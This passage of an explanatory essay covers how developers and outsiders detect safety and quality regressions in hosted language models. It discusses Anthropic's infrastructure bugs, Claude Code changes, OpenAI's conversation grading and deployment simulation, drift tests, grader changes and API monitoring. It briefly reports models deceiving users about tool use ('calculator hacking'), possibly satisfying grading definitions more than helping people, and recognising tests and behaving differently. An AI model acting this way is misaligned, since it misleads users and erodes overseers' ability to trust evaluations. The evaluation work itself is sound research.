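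A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had also hidden the word-selection fault. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in the compiler. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated operations, so the same question could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the servers that handle real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests. His criticism is reasonable because a test that compares the selected words with the correct ones doesn't need thousands of graded conversations, although it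 too might have missed a bug this erratic.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Something similar happened again a few months later. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a new wave of complaints to three product changes:

- On 4 March 2026, it reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, to cut delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
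- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed four days later.

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change made answers slightly worse, so releasing it was mainly a misjudgement about what users wanted. The reasoning bug got through code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression from the instruction to be brief, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

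This was also a loss of quality, not a known safety regression, and the causes were again hard to separate because their dates overlapped. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly and to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable.

### Classifying real conversations

A developer can track harmful behaviour directly by having a second language model grade a sample of real conversations. OpenAI did this when it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. The table shows how much less often the new version gave undesired answers than the 15 August version (first two columns) and GPT-4o (last column). The fixed-test figures are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

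| Subject | Fixed tests, automated grading | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but by different amounts. The clinicians' figures are lower, perhaps because their baseline, GPT-4o, was different. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same definitions of a good answer to train and grade the model, so the model may have learned to satisfy the definitions better than it learned to help people. The clinicians rated about 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for the real traffic.

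Grading single answers can also miss harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be "spread across messages".

### Replaying conversations on a new version

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate these rates before a release, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations and replace the old model's last answer with one from the new model. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to check the predictions.

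OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Its method had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so it might predict 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate was 10. When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

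The method was less useful for small changes. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the real one was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

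A developer could reduce such errors by also replaying the conversations on the old version and comparing the two replays, since some flaws in the method would affect both equally. But the users in a replay can't respond to the new answer. The sample also leaves out Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

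### Repeating a fixed test

Asking every version the same questions prevents changes in users from affecting the comparison. But answers vary between runs, so the tester has to know how much variation is normal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured this by running each model twice on the same questions. Kaplan also trained two small open models on data with different proportions of harmful medical advice, to see how large a change had to be for the test to detect it.

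With 30 questions on self-interested behaviour, each asked in six wordings, the test could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always answered well. For models with more varied answers, the smallest detectable change was about 6 to 11 points. Many published rates of harmful behaviour are far smaller than these changes. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per model, and rewording the same question doesn't produce independent answers. Most of the noise came from the models. The grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 answers twice, so adding questions would help more than improving the grader.

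The result also depended heavily on the model's settings. One model that could reason before answering was trained on data that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, it scored about the same as a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Developers of hosted models change such settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. There is no sign that this made Claude less safe, but Kaplan's finding is a good reason to rerun safety tests after such a change.

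Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real conversations and 5.1% for replayed ones.

### When the grader changes

If a developer improves its classifier while tracking a trend, the improvement can look like a change in the model. The effect is largest for rare behaviour, because false positives can greatly outnumber real cases.

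Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, close to OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%. A classifier catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In every 10,000 messages, it flags about 0.9 real cases and 10 false ones. If the developer halves the false positives, the total falls from 10.9 to 5.9, a 46% drop in the recorded rate, even though the real rate hasn't changed. If instead the real rate doubled and the classifier stayed the same, the recorded rate would rise by only 8%.

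OpenAI warns that its future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its definitions and tools will change. The best remedy is to keep the old conversations and regrade them with the new classifier, so that the same classifier covers the whole period. If privacy rules require the developer to delete old conversations, it can run both classifiers side by side for a few weeks and measure the difference. The developer also needs a set of conversations labelled by people, to check whether either classifier is right.

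Kaplan is only partly right that an unchanged grader's biases cancel out when it compares two versions. Kaplan's own grader recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so a real rise of 10 percentage points in such answers would appear as 7.7. The biases also stop cancelling if the grader makes different mistakes on each version. If a new model gives bad advice in more careful language, the grader may miss more of it and record an improvement. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of answers from every new version.

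### Monitoring from outside

Outsiders can often tell that a hosted model has changed, even when its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) covers hourly checks of 189 access points at ten providers over more than four months. Each check recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, which can shift even when the answers look the same. The study found 37 suspected changes across 29 access points. The providers did not confirm all of these changes. With over half a million checks, even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about five false alarms.

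*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames change detection as a test of whether the model's parameters are still the same. Such a test can show that the model changed, but not whether the new version is more dangerous. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses building on hosted models run their own regression tests, as they would for any other software they depend on.

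Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Half went through ChatGPT's ordinary interface and half through the API, the connection programmers use. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the ordinary interface, so an audit that uses only the API can misrepresent what the public experiences. When they tested the same model name through the API two months apart, the balance between good and bad behaviour reversed.

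This is good evidence that an outsider can't rely on a model's name to identify its version. The size of the differences is less certain, because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at just 0.41.

Outsiders can get larger samples from public collections of chats. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat. Its estimates of real rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. An outside auditor could use this method to find a large regression, but not a 20% one.

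### What large numbers leave unsolved

With enough conversations, grading errors become a bigger problem than chance. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 conversations and a developer grades a million on each version, chance will typically shift the rate ratio by only about 4–5%. But if the grader misses an extra 10% of the bad answers on the new version, the ratio will be 10% too low however many conversations the developer grades. Crash counts also have reporting problems, but two experts would rarely disagree about whether an airbag deployed.

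Some harms also develop too slowly for a short trial to detect. If an update makes people more dependent on a chatbot, the effect may take months to appear, and the developer would have to keep a randomly chosen control group on the old version throughout. Few developers would want to do this, given how often they release new models.

The rarest harms are hard to detect even at this scale. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million users contributes to a serious injury for one in ten million of them each week, or 80 people. A test group of 1% of users would have fewer than one case a week, so detecting a doubling would take about five months, even if the developer heard about every case. In practice it would hear about few of them, because no rule like NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires hospitals or families to tell the developer which version someone was using.
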